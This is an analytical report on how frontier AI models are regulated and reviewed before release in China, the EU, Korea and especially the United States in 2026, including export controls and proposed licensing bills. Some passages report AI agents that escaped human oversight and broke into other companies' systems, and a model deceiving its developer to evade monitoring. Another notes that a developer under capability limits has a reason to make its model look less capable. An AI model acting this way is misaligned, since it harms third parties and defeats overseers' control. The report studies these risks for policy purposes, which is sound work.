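The review mostly concerns what the model writes. A document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions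 it should answer. Officials then test the model with their own questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass this part of the test. The review can therefore detect common faults but would probably miss a rare, disastrous one. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them.

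### Approval and the success of Chinese models

China now produces the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), although they are some months behind the strongest American models. Chinese developers reached this position while the filing rule was in force, which is evidence against the claim that requiring approval before launch stops a country from building advanced AI.

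But China's rule applies late in a model's development. A developer can finish training and internal testing before it needs permission, and can sell to foreign users without the review. Publishing weights may not count as a "service" under the measures, so a company may be able to publish a model for researchers around the world while its Chinese chatbot is still waiting for approval. The success of Chinese open models is therefore mainly evidence about a system that permits training by default but requires approval for public services. A rule that required approval before training could have a very different effect.

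Other factors have both helped and hindered Chinese developers. China has many skilled engineers, large technology companies and strong government support for AI. Its developers can also learn from published American research, and OpenAI accused one of them, DeepSeek, of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. These controls, rather than the filing rule, may explain much of the remaining gap.

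Approval can still harm companies even if the industry succeeds. A wait of several months takes up much of the time in which a new model is competitive, and Baidu can bear it more easily than a start-up with little cash. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how quickly new applications appeared before and after local offices introduced the simpler registration for them, and by checking whether small companies gained most.

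### Evidence of effects so far

None of the three laws requires approval for training or internal testing, so they cannot provide evidence about the effects of such a requirement. They could show whether duties without approval make developers more careful, but it is too early to tell. The EU has been able to fine developers of large models only since August 2026, and Korea will not fine anyone before January 2027.

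The evidence on innovation comes mostly from China's record, which has no comparison group. The clearest result on regulator learning is Spain's guidelines, which are based on a sandbox with 12 systems. There is no useful comparison of accidents, because China's tests measure unacceptable answers before launch, while the EU's incident reports cover serious harm such as deaths or damage to infrastructure. Even complete figures from both would not show which default was safer.

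Release dates would be easier to compare. Large developers sell the same model in many countries, so researchers could measure how much later it reaches users in the EU or Korea than in countries without such duties. They would have to separate the effect of the AI laws from the effects of data-protection and competition law, which can also delay a launch in Europe.

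## Testing of frontier models in the United States in 2026

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to get permission before it trains, tests or releases a frontier model. A few states impose binding duties, mostly to publish information and report incidents. In June 2026, however, the federal government made one company restrict two new models and influenced which customers could use another company's. For several weeks, federal practice looked much more like approval-first regulation, although the law remains permissive.

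### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Korea uses. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot refuse a release.

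The law also covers models that a company uses only in-house, which the EU's rules largely do not. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are not public, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries each year.

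The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was still a negative list, because the developer would have judged the risk first. According to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with the wording of California's SB 53, which contains no such ban. The version that became law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

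Illinois joined them in July 2026 with a law that Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the strongest American framework so far. States have kept legislating even though the Trump administration, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees much AI regulation as an obstacle to beating China. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

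### The June order

The federal government began to change its policy out of concern about hacking. In the spring Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could find software flaws well enough to help criminals attack important networks. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to design a review process.

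Under the order, the agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP.

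Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30 days are a limit on access, not a waiting period, so a developer may release its model before the evaluators finish. The review is therefore formally weaker than notice-and-wait. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a participating developer cannot hold the agencies to the 30-day limit.

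The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form, but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate. They sell to federal agencies, defence contractors, banks and hospitals, and some of these customers may come to expect government testing.

### The export control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

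On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had unveiled days earlier. The department acted under its separate power to control exports of sensitive technology. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to such technology as an export, even inside the country.

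Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company probably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. The law firm advises other developers to consider whether they need such checks, and calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

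Anthropic later said that the directive followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (summarised in MLex, 2026). Anthropic had presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos, suitable for general users, so a way around its safeguards would have undermined the case for releasing it widely.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other publicly available models also pose. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes him as saying that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis. His criticism is serious because he had seen relevant evidence, though he also works for an AI security company. If Stamos was right, the suspension had drawbacks and prevented little harm, since attackers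 could have used another model.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the less dangerous model. This can make sense because a model's risk depends on who can use it as well as on what it can do. A powerful model used only by 20 vetted defenders may be safer than a weaker one that anyone can use, especially if the weaker model's safeguards have a known flaw.

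The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after a review of national security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days. Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 gradually and offer Mythos 5 to American organisations. It also said it would coordinate with the government before giving access to more partners, including those abroad, so some vetting continued after the formal controls ended.

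The episode combined permissive-by-default and approval-first regulation. Anthropic released the models without permission, the government stopped them within days, and Anthropic then needed the government's agreement to bring them back. This was fast for an intervention after a test had begun. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after the collision in San Francisco. The intervention was also effective, because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its suppliers controlled, so the company could turn them off for everyone. But nobody outside the government can judge whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks without knowing what the government's review found.

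The control also affected policy abroad. In August Ha Jung-woo, a senior Korean AI strategy official, cited it as a reason for Korea to develop its own frontier models and warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A decision in Washington can cut off a Korean bank's access to an American model even if the bank's own regulator has approved its use.

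### GPT-5.6 Sol and the list of customers

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with strong coding, biology and cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI limited the first release to about 20 customers at the administration's request.

Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the list. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which by itself would only be reporting. However, O'Brien reports that OpenAI said only customers approved by the administration could use Sol. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reports that the government approved access customer by customer. Government approval is more likely, because OpenAI objected to a "government access process" and said it should not become the long-term default.

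The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Sol's abilities in biology were among the reasons for the scrutiny, so the review was already broader than the June order, whose benchmark covers only hacking. Quartz also reports that the restricted release went beyond the voluntary framework. The order allows the government and a developer to choose early partners together, but the agencies had not yet designed the process.

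OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company acknowledged that the model could still pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. OpenAI objected that the government's process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

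That objection has some force. Korea's network separation rule had the same problem, since it stopped banks from using frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own defences. A short preview can reduce the problem by giving selected defenders a head start over attackers, but it does less for a small hospital or local utility that is not selected.

### Whether the voluntary review worked as approval

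*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. The remark is a brief aside with no supporting example.

The events of June support the view that the US system was approval-first in practice, whatever its legal name. Fable 5 after 12 June, and each new Sol customer during the preview, had to wait for the government to reply. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

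A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. This accurately describes the June order, and OpenAI could probably have lawfully refused the government's request. But OpenAI was negotiating two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to shut down two models. A company in that position would reasonably expect a refusal to have consequences, even if nobody threatened it.

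The government had other leverage too. Before these events, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about military uses of AI, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic sued. The government gave a separate reason for the export control, so this history does not show that it was retaliating, but a developer might still doubt that a review would depend only on the model.

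A voluntary review can work as an approval requirement even without any threat, as Pennsylvania's permit for self-driving tests did. A review is voluntary in practice only if a developer can decline it with little harm to itself, and in June 2026 an American frontier developer probably could not.

Other evidence weighs against describing the whole year's testing as an approval regime. The clearest cases date from June and July, when the agencies had not yet finished their framework and the government was improvising. The delays were much shorter than under China's review. Anthropic regained permission to offer both its models, and OpenAI described its restriction as a temporary step towards wider release. It is harder to tell whether later models have needed similar agreement, because the process is secret.

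The federal government therefore applied something close to approval to a few models at release, without a licensing law. This gave it some of the control over risk that a licence provides, but developers lacked the usual protections, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat sponsoring a rival bill, complained that political appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, had begun to miss the previous administration's style of regulation. They may have preferred stricter written rules to looser, unpredictable ones.

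### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions that were still open, including how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether participation would really be voluntary. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed the framework with large technology companies the next day but did not publish it.

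Three people familiar with the policy said that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). These models are cheaper and less capable than the best American ones, and the administration did not want to help China by imposing heavy rules. Both are sensible reasons to exempt today's open models.

The exemption for open models is harder to defend as a lasting rule. Under the June order, only models above a threshold of hacking ability qualify for review, so the exemption makes a difference only once an open model crosses that threshold. Review before release would be most valuable then, because the government could not turn off an open model as it did Fable 5. This may soon matter, since the best open models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones.

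In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the group's main complaint, that secrecy helps the biggest developers. These developers have seen the rules and can plan training, security and launch dates around them. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the government's briefings.

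The advantage is probably modest for now, since few small companies can train a model that would reach the threshold, but it could grow as hacking ability becomes cheaper to train. The reported exemption for open-source developers only partly solves the problem, because a company cannot safely rely on an exemption it knows only from anonymous sources.

Secrecy also limits what regulators learn. Under an unpublished framework, the government and one developer may find a good safeguard without anyone else hearing about it, so competitors cannot copy it the way UK crowdfunding platforms copied each other's accepted methods. Outside researchers cannot check whether the benchmark predicts real attacks, and Congress has no record of results when it writes a permanent law.

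The June order keeps some of the testing process secret. The benchmark is classified, and developers who share a model can expect confidentiality, protection of their intellectual property and limits on disclosure. A public test could show attackers which abilities the government finds most worrying or which weaknesses it has not yet fixed, and developers might train their models to score below the threshold. A company would also hesitate to give officials access to its most valuable product if competitors might learn how it works.

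These are good reasons to withhold test questions, scores and technical details, but not to keep the procedure itself secret. The government could publish who makes each decision, how long a review may take, which types of model it covers and how a developer can challenge the result. China, for example, has published the risks and pass marks that companies must use when they test their own chatbots. Publishing that much about a cybersecurity review would reveal little to an attacker.

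The reviewers' independence is also a concern. By November the Commerce Department's testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Close contact could help the government act quickly on a dangerous result, but it could also make staff reluctant to report a finding that the White House does not want.

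### Outside auditors by 31 December

The administration has since tried to get companies to do more of the checking themselves. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton.

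Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company promised:

- By 31 December 2026, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

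The pledges remain voluntary. The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and release several models before the auditor reports on any of them. An audit also does not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

An auditor could still find problems that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. Its usefulness will depend on whether it can see unreleased models, talk to staff freely and publish its conclusions. Companies hire their own auditors, so they may prefer one that asks for less. Consumer protection law might add some pressure, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it could act only after the company had broken the promise.

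These pledges are closer to self-regulation than to approval. A government that already approved every important release would have less need for them, so they are slight evidence that review before release has not become routine. They may also be meant to cover risks that appear before a model reaches the government's reviewers, as happened during the summer.

### AI agents in other companies' systems

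In July 2026, while the agencies were still writing the framework, AI agents broke into real companies' systems. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls them rogue agents, meaning they were not simply tools of human hackers.

Twenty organisations and several individuals wrote to the Senate on 16 September about a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" during the summer and accounts from whistleblowers. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, refers to models that escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. It also accuses AI companies of not being fully transparent about cases where they lost control of unreleased models.

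The letter's signatories campaign for binding safety rules, and they chose incidents that support their case. The letter names no model or victim and gives no estimate of losses, so it cannot establish how serious the break-ins were. But if developers lost control of models before releasing them, at least some of the danger came from training or from internal evaluation and use.

Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the harm in those cases. In the cost model from the first section, the share of harmful tests that a release review catches is zero if the harm happens before the review, however good the review is. Like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the companies whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in a test, although the harm was very different.

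None of the American measures requires permission at that earlier stage:

| Measure | Training and internal use | Outside testing | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk summaries and incident reports | Incident reports | Published report and incident reports |
| June order | Developer may ask if its model is covered | Voluntary government access beforehand | No permission |
| Practice in June 2026 | No approval | Approval of customers for Sol and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 offline until the government agreed |
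| December pledges | Internal team to monitor safety | No separate pledge | No permission |

The June order's benchmark would also have measured the wrong thing for an agent that breaks into a company without instructions. It tests whether a model can carry out an advanced attack, but not whether the model will do so on its own, perhaps because an attack is the quickest way to finish its task. Two models with equal hacking ability can differ greatly in how likely they are to do this. A release review could test for it by giving agents ordinary work in a realistic environment and watching what they do. Such a test would be worth adding for models that do reach the public, but reviewers would have to run it in a closed network to avoid the risk of causing a real attack.

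The reporting duty in California's SB 53 looks like a better fit, but it leaves out some harmful incidents. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent entered a company's network, copied its files and cost the company $5 million, the agent's developer would have to report this only if the agent had also deceived the developer in that way, and the report would be confidential.

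Criminal law is hard to apply to a developer whose agent attacks a company against the developer's wishes. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but these offences generally require intent, and the developer may only have been careless. The company could sue for negligence if it can find out whose agent was responsible.

An easy first step would be to broaden the duty to report so that it applies whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, even if the damage is small. Tests could continue, and regulators could learn how often this happens and which precautions failed, as California now tries to do with driverless cars that block the road. Preventing the break-ins would require controls on internal testing, such as isolating agents from the internet, monitoring them as they work, and giving someone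 the authority to stop a run.

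## Proposals for licences, waiting periods and waivers for frontier AI

Several American proposals would impose legal controls on frontier models. They differ in when they would stop a developer, and in whether the developer would need the government's consent or could proceed unless the government objected. One older bill would instead let AI companies apply for relief from existing federal rules. Congress has passed none of them.

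### Early designs and the comparison with drugs

Researchers had worked out the main options by 2024. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons not to rely on acting after the fact. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers could not reliably prevent misuse of released models. And a model can spread quickly, through theft or publication by its developer. The paper proposed that governments set and enforce safety standards and require developers to register and report. The strongest tool it considered was a licence for deployment, and possibly for development. It also warned that such rules could slow innovation or serve the interests of large companies.

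*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed an approval procedure for only the largest projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue after release. Salvador expected problems with developers who deploy without permission and with deciding what makes a model ready. The reviewer would also need reliable experiments and a way to let clearly safe models skip the process.

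Supporters of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined how well the comparison holds and found several places where it fits badly:

- A drug is a fixed substance, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product.
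- A drug trial estimates the frequency of harms that doctors can mostly name in advance. For frontier AI, nobody can list all the important harms or put probabilities on them.
- A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, while harm from a model can spread to people who never used it.
- A drug usually has one responsible manufacturer. With AI, the developer, the cloud company, the firm that builds an application and the user may each contribute to an accident.

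They thought regulators should experiment and learn from other kinds of AI regulation while testing methods improve. They did not rule out that approval could work.

American drug law, the standard example of approval-first regulation, requires the FDA's approval to sell a new drug but not to test it on people. For tests, the government's check is notice-and-wait. A company sends the FDA its plan and may usually begin after 30 days unless the agency stops it. An ethics board must also approve the trial.

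Another option is to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the usual argument for this, that developers can experiment without a licence. The usual reply is that rules on models burden only a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. The essay finds serious objections to both arguments, and cites the EU's AI Act as evidence that rules on uses can be more onerous than rules on models. A hospital, a bank and a school might each have to comply separately for the same model.

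### The MONITOR Act

In autumn 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require government testing before release. The newer bills give more detail about what happens after the test.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is the clearest case of a positive list among the current bills. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations, private bodies that check models against set requirements, would test it. If the regulator did not respond, the model would stay off the market unless the law provided for tacit approval.

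The requirement applies at release, so on its own it would not have prevented break-ins by models that developers were still testing. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. Such monitors could see a model months before a release reviewer does. Schiff wanted the law to require them at every company, because a voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it.

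### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company deployed it, internally or externally. The model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if the danger seemed unacceptable. This power looks more like a veto than a required approval, so once a model had passed, the developer could probably deploy it without hearing from the secretary. But the developer would presumably have to wait for the evaluators to finish.

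The test before internal deployment is the most important difference from MONITOR. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justified the bill partly by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". An evaluation before internal use could catch some of these models, but it would miss a model that causes harm during training or the evaluation itself, unless the evaluators also checked how well the company had isolated it.

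The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company whose network an agent broke into could claim its losses without showing that the developer intended the attack. Liability gives developers a reason to stay careful after a model has passed its tests, when a licence alone might encourage them to relax.

The draft's most unusual power would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit the pace of development. The centre could require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

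A limit on capabilities requires a reliable way to measure them, and a developer under such a limit would have a reason to make its model look less capable. Limits on computing power are easier to check but less closely related to the danger. A regulator would probably need both kinds of limit.

Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. For those 18 months, the act would therefore work mainly as a negative list with strong emergency powers.

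### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Lori Trahan as its Democratic co-lead. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would register developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, receive incident reports, and license the independent organisations that check the developers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders.

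Under this bill, the government would license the examiners, but developers would not need a licence for their models and could carry on unless the government acted. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as mainly a way for the government to see what developers are doing, with a large penalty in reserve.

The July bill would have improved on California's SB 53 in one respect, by counting loss of control and theft of a model's weights as critical safety incidents even if no one was hurt. An agent that entered a company's network and caused $5 million in damage might therefore count, depending on how regulators read "loss of control". Regulators could take a long time to settle that. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled on a definition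 of a reportable incident.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. It has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three bills, but it keeps the independent evaluators and a power to block dangerous models. Like MONITOR and SAFE, it leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the original would have overridden state law in three areas.

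### The Senate draft

Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a September Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

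The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on who would run the tests or how much power the government would have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which could end the incident reporting that California already requires.

A power to block is still permissive by default, because the government would have to find a reason to object and defend it in court. Under MONITOR, the developer has to obtain approval first. The difference would be small in practice if every developer handed over its model months in advance, but large if the government first heard about a model on the day of its release.

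None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. In early December, however, the only bipartisan bill in Hashim and colleagues' comparison was the SAFE draft from the House. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control.

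### Amodei's plan for a wait before internal use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers should have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and that the government should be able to block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

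The waiting period most resembles notice-and-wait, applied to a company's own research. It addresses a danger that a release licence does not, because a company can use a powerful model to build an even more powerful one without releasing either. Evaluators would have two or three months to look for faults in the model before it could pass them on to its successor, for instance by writing flawed training code.

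The company could continue its research with older models during the wait, so it would lose only the extra progress that the new model would have made possible. That is much less than it would lose by stopping work for 90 days, but the loss grows as new models get better at research. Anthropic says it will try a shorter version, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

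SB 27, a California bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would delay the use of new models for AI research, limit the computing power companies can devote to that research, and possibly limit the growth of capabilities directly. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill as a response to an urgent situation, but would not have endorsed a similar one a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

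### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, proposed in September 2025, takes the permissive approach. It would let a company that develops or uses AI ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal rule for two years, with renewals up to ten years in total. The company would have to describe the risks to consumers and its plan for reducing them. The office would pass the request to the agency responsible for the rule and presume that the agency had no objection if it did not answer within 90 days.

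The SANDBOX Act would change very little for frontier models, because no federal rule requires permission to train, test or release one. It would matter more to a company that wants to put such a model into a medical device or a financial service, which federal agencies already regulate. The benefits and weaknesses of the UK and Korean sandboxes are therefore a reasonable guide to what the act might do, but a poor guide to what a licence for frontier models would do.

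Cruz's support for both waivers and the Senate draft is less contradictory than it looks, because someone can think agencies regulate ordinary AI products too heavily and still think the government should be able to stop a model that could help build a nuclear weapon.

| Proposal | What it would control | Who would test | If the government does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent organisations | The model stays unreleased |
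| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use and release | Government evaluators in the company | A model that has passed can probably go ahead |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, by order | Independent organisations | The developer goes ahead |
| Senate draft | Release | Not agreed | The developer goes ahead |
| Amodei's plan | Training, and use in building the next model | Outside testers and evaluators in the company | Use in research begins after 60 to 90 days |
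| SANDBOX Act | Existing federal rules | The company, under conditions | The office presumes the agency has no objection |

### How far AI advances during a wait

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models.

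A period of *m* months therefore covers *m*/3.6 doublings. Ninety days is just under three months, or about 0.8 of a doubling, which multiplies the task length by about 1.8. The table shows the same calculation for the other periods in the proposals, starting from a task length of 27 hours.

| Period | Doublings | Task length at the end, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (shorter wait in Amodei's plan) | 0.5 | 39 hours |
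| 90 days (longer wait in Amodei's plan) | 0.8 | 48 hours |
| 180 days (rule-writing in the July FRONTIER Act) | 1.6 | 84 hours |
| 18 months (start of most SAFE provisions) | 5 | 864 hours |

The last figure is about five months of full-time work. If legislators passed the SAFE draft today with current models in mind, its main provisions would first apply to models that could do tasks 32 times as long as those current models can do. Detailed rules written into the statute could be out of date before they took effect, which is a good reason to let the regulator update them. The immediate emergency power also becomes much more important.

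The calculation shows how quickly evidence and rules go out of date. A 90-day wait would not necessarily slow AI by 0.8 of a doubling, because METR's trend describes the best public models over time, and developers would continue most of their work while one model waited. Task length also does not measure danger, since a model can succeed at long programming tasks without being any more likely to attack a network. The trend itself could speed up or slow down.

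Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly 0.4 of a doubling on METR's trend. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and its competitors have not stopped.

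This estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so it depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. It also concerns one company acting alone. A waiting period required by law for every frontier developer could have a larger effect, especially if AI already does much of the research that the wait would interrupt. But the main benefit of a short wait would probably be giving evaluators time to find a fault, and it would achieve little if they did not use that time.

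### Delay and wrongful refusal

Companies worry that a 90-day review will take longer than 90 days. Korea's experience supports this concern, since approvals there under a 30-day rule took four to five months on average. A five-month delay would span 1.4 doublings on METR's trend, and a model might be obsolete by the time it was approved.

Legislators can set a deadline after which the developer may proceed, but this weakens the review. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem in its comments on a proposed federal framework, which would require government testing before release but let developers proceed if the testers did not finish in time. The requirement's effectiveness would depend on the testing agency's staff and tools, and the agency could fall behind if developers all submitted their models in the same month. A better rule might let the agency extend the deadline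 once, for a stated reason, and limit release to a small group of users in the meantime.

Wrongful refusal is harder to observe. With the illustrative values in the first section's cost model, review would stop seven safe tests for every harmful one it caught. That could still be worthwhile if the harm were very large, but not for modest risks, so a licence makes most sense for a small number of models with potentially catastrophic abilities.

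The government can already wrongly refuse a model's release without a licensing law. In August, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants stronger regulation, so it had a reason to emphasise this. If that description is accurate, a law with published criteria could lead to fewer wrongful refusals than current practice, though it would lead to more than having no review at all.

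A right to go to court, as in the Senate draft, would help less than it seems to, because a case could easily last longer than a model's useful life. It would mostly help in later cases, because the regulator would learn from a judgment which reasons are acceptable.

### The charge of regulatory capture

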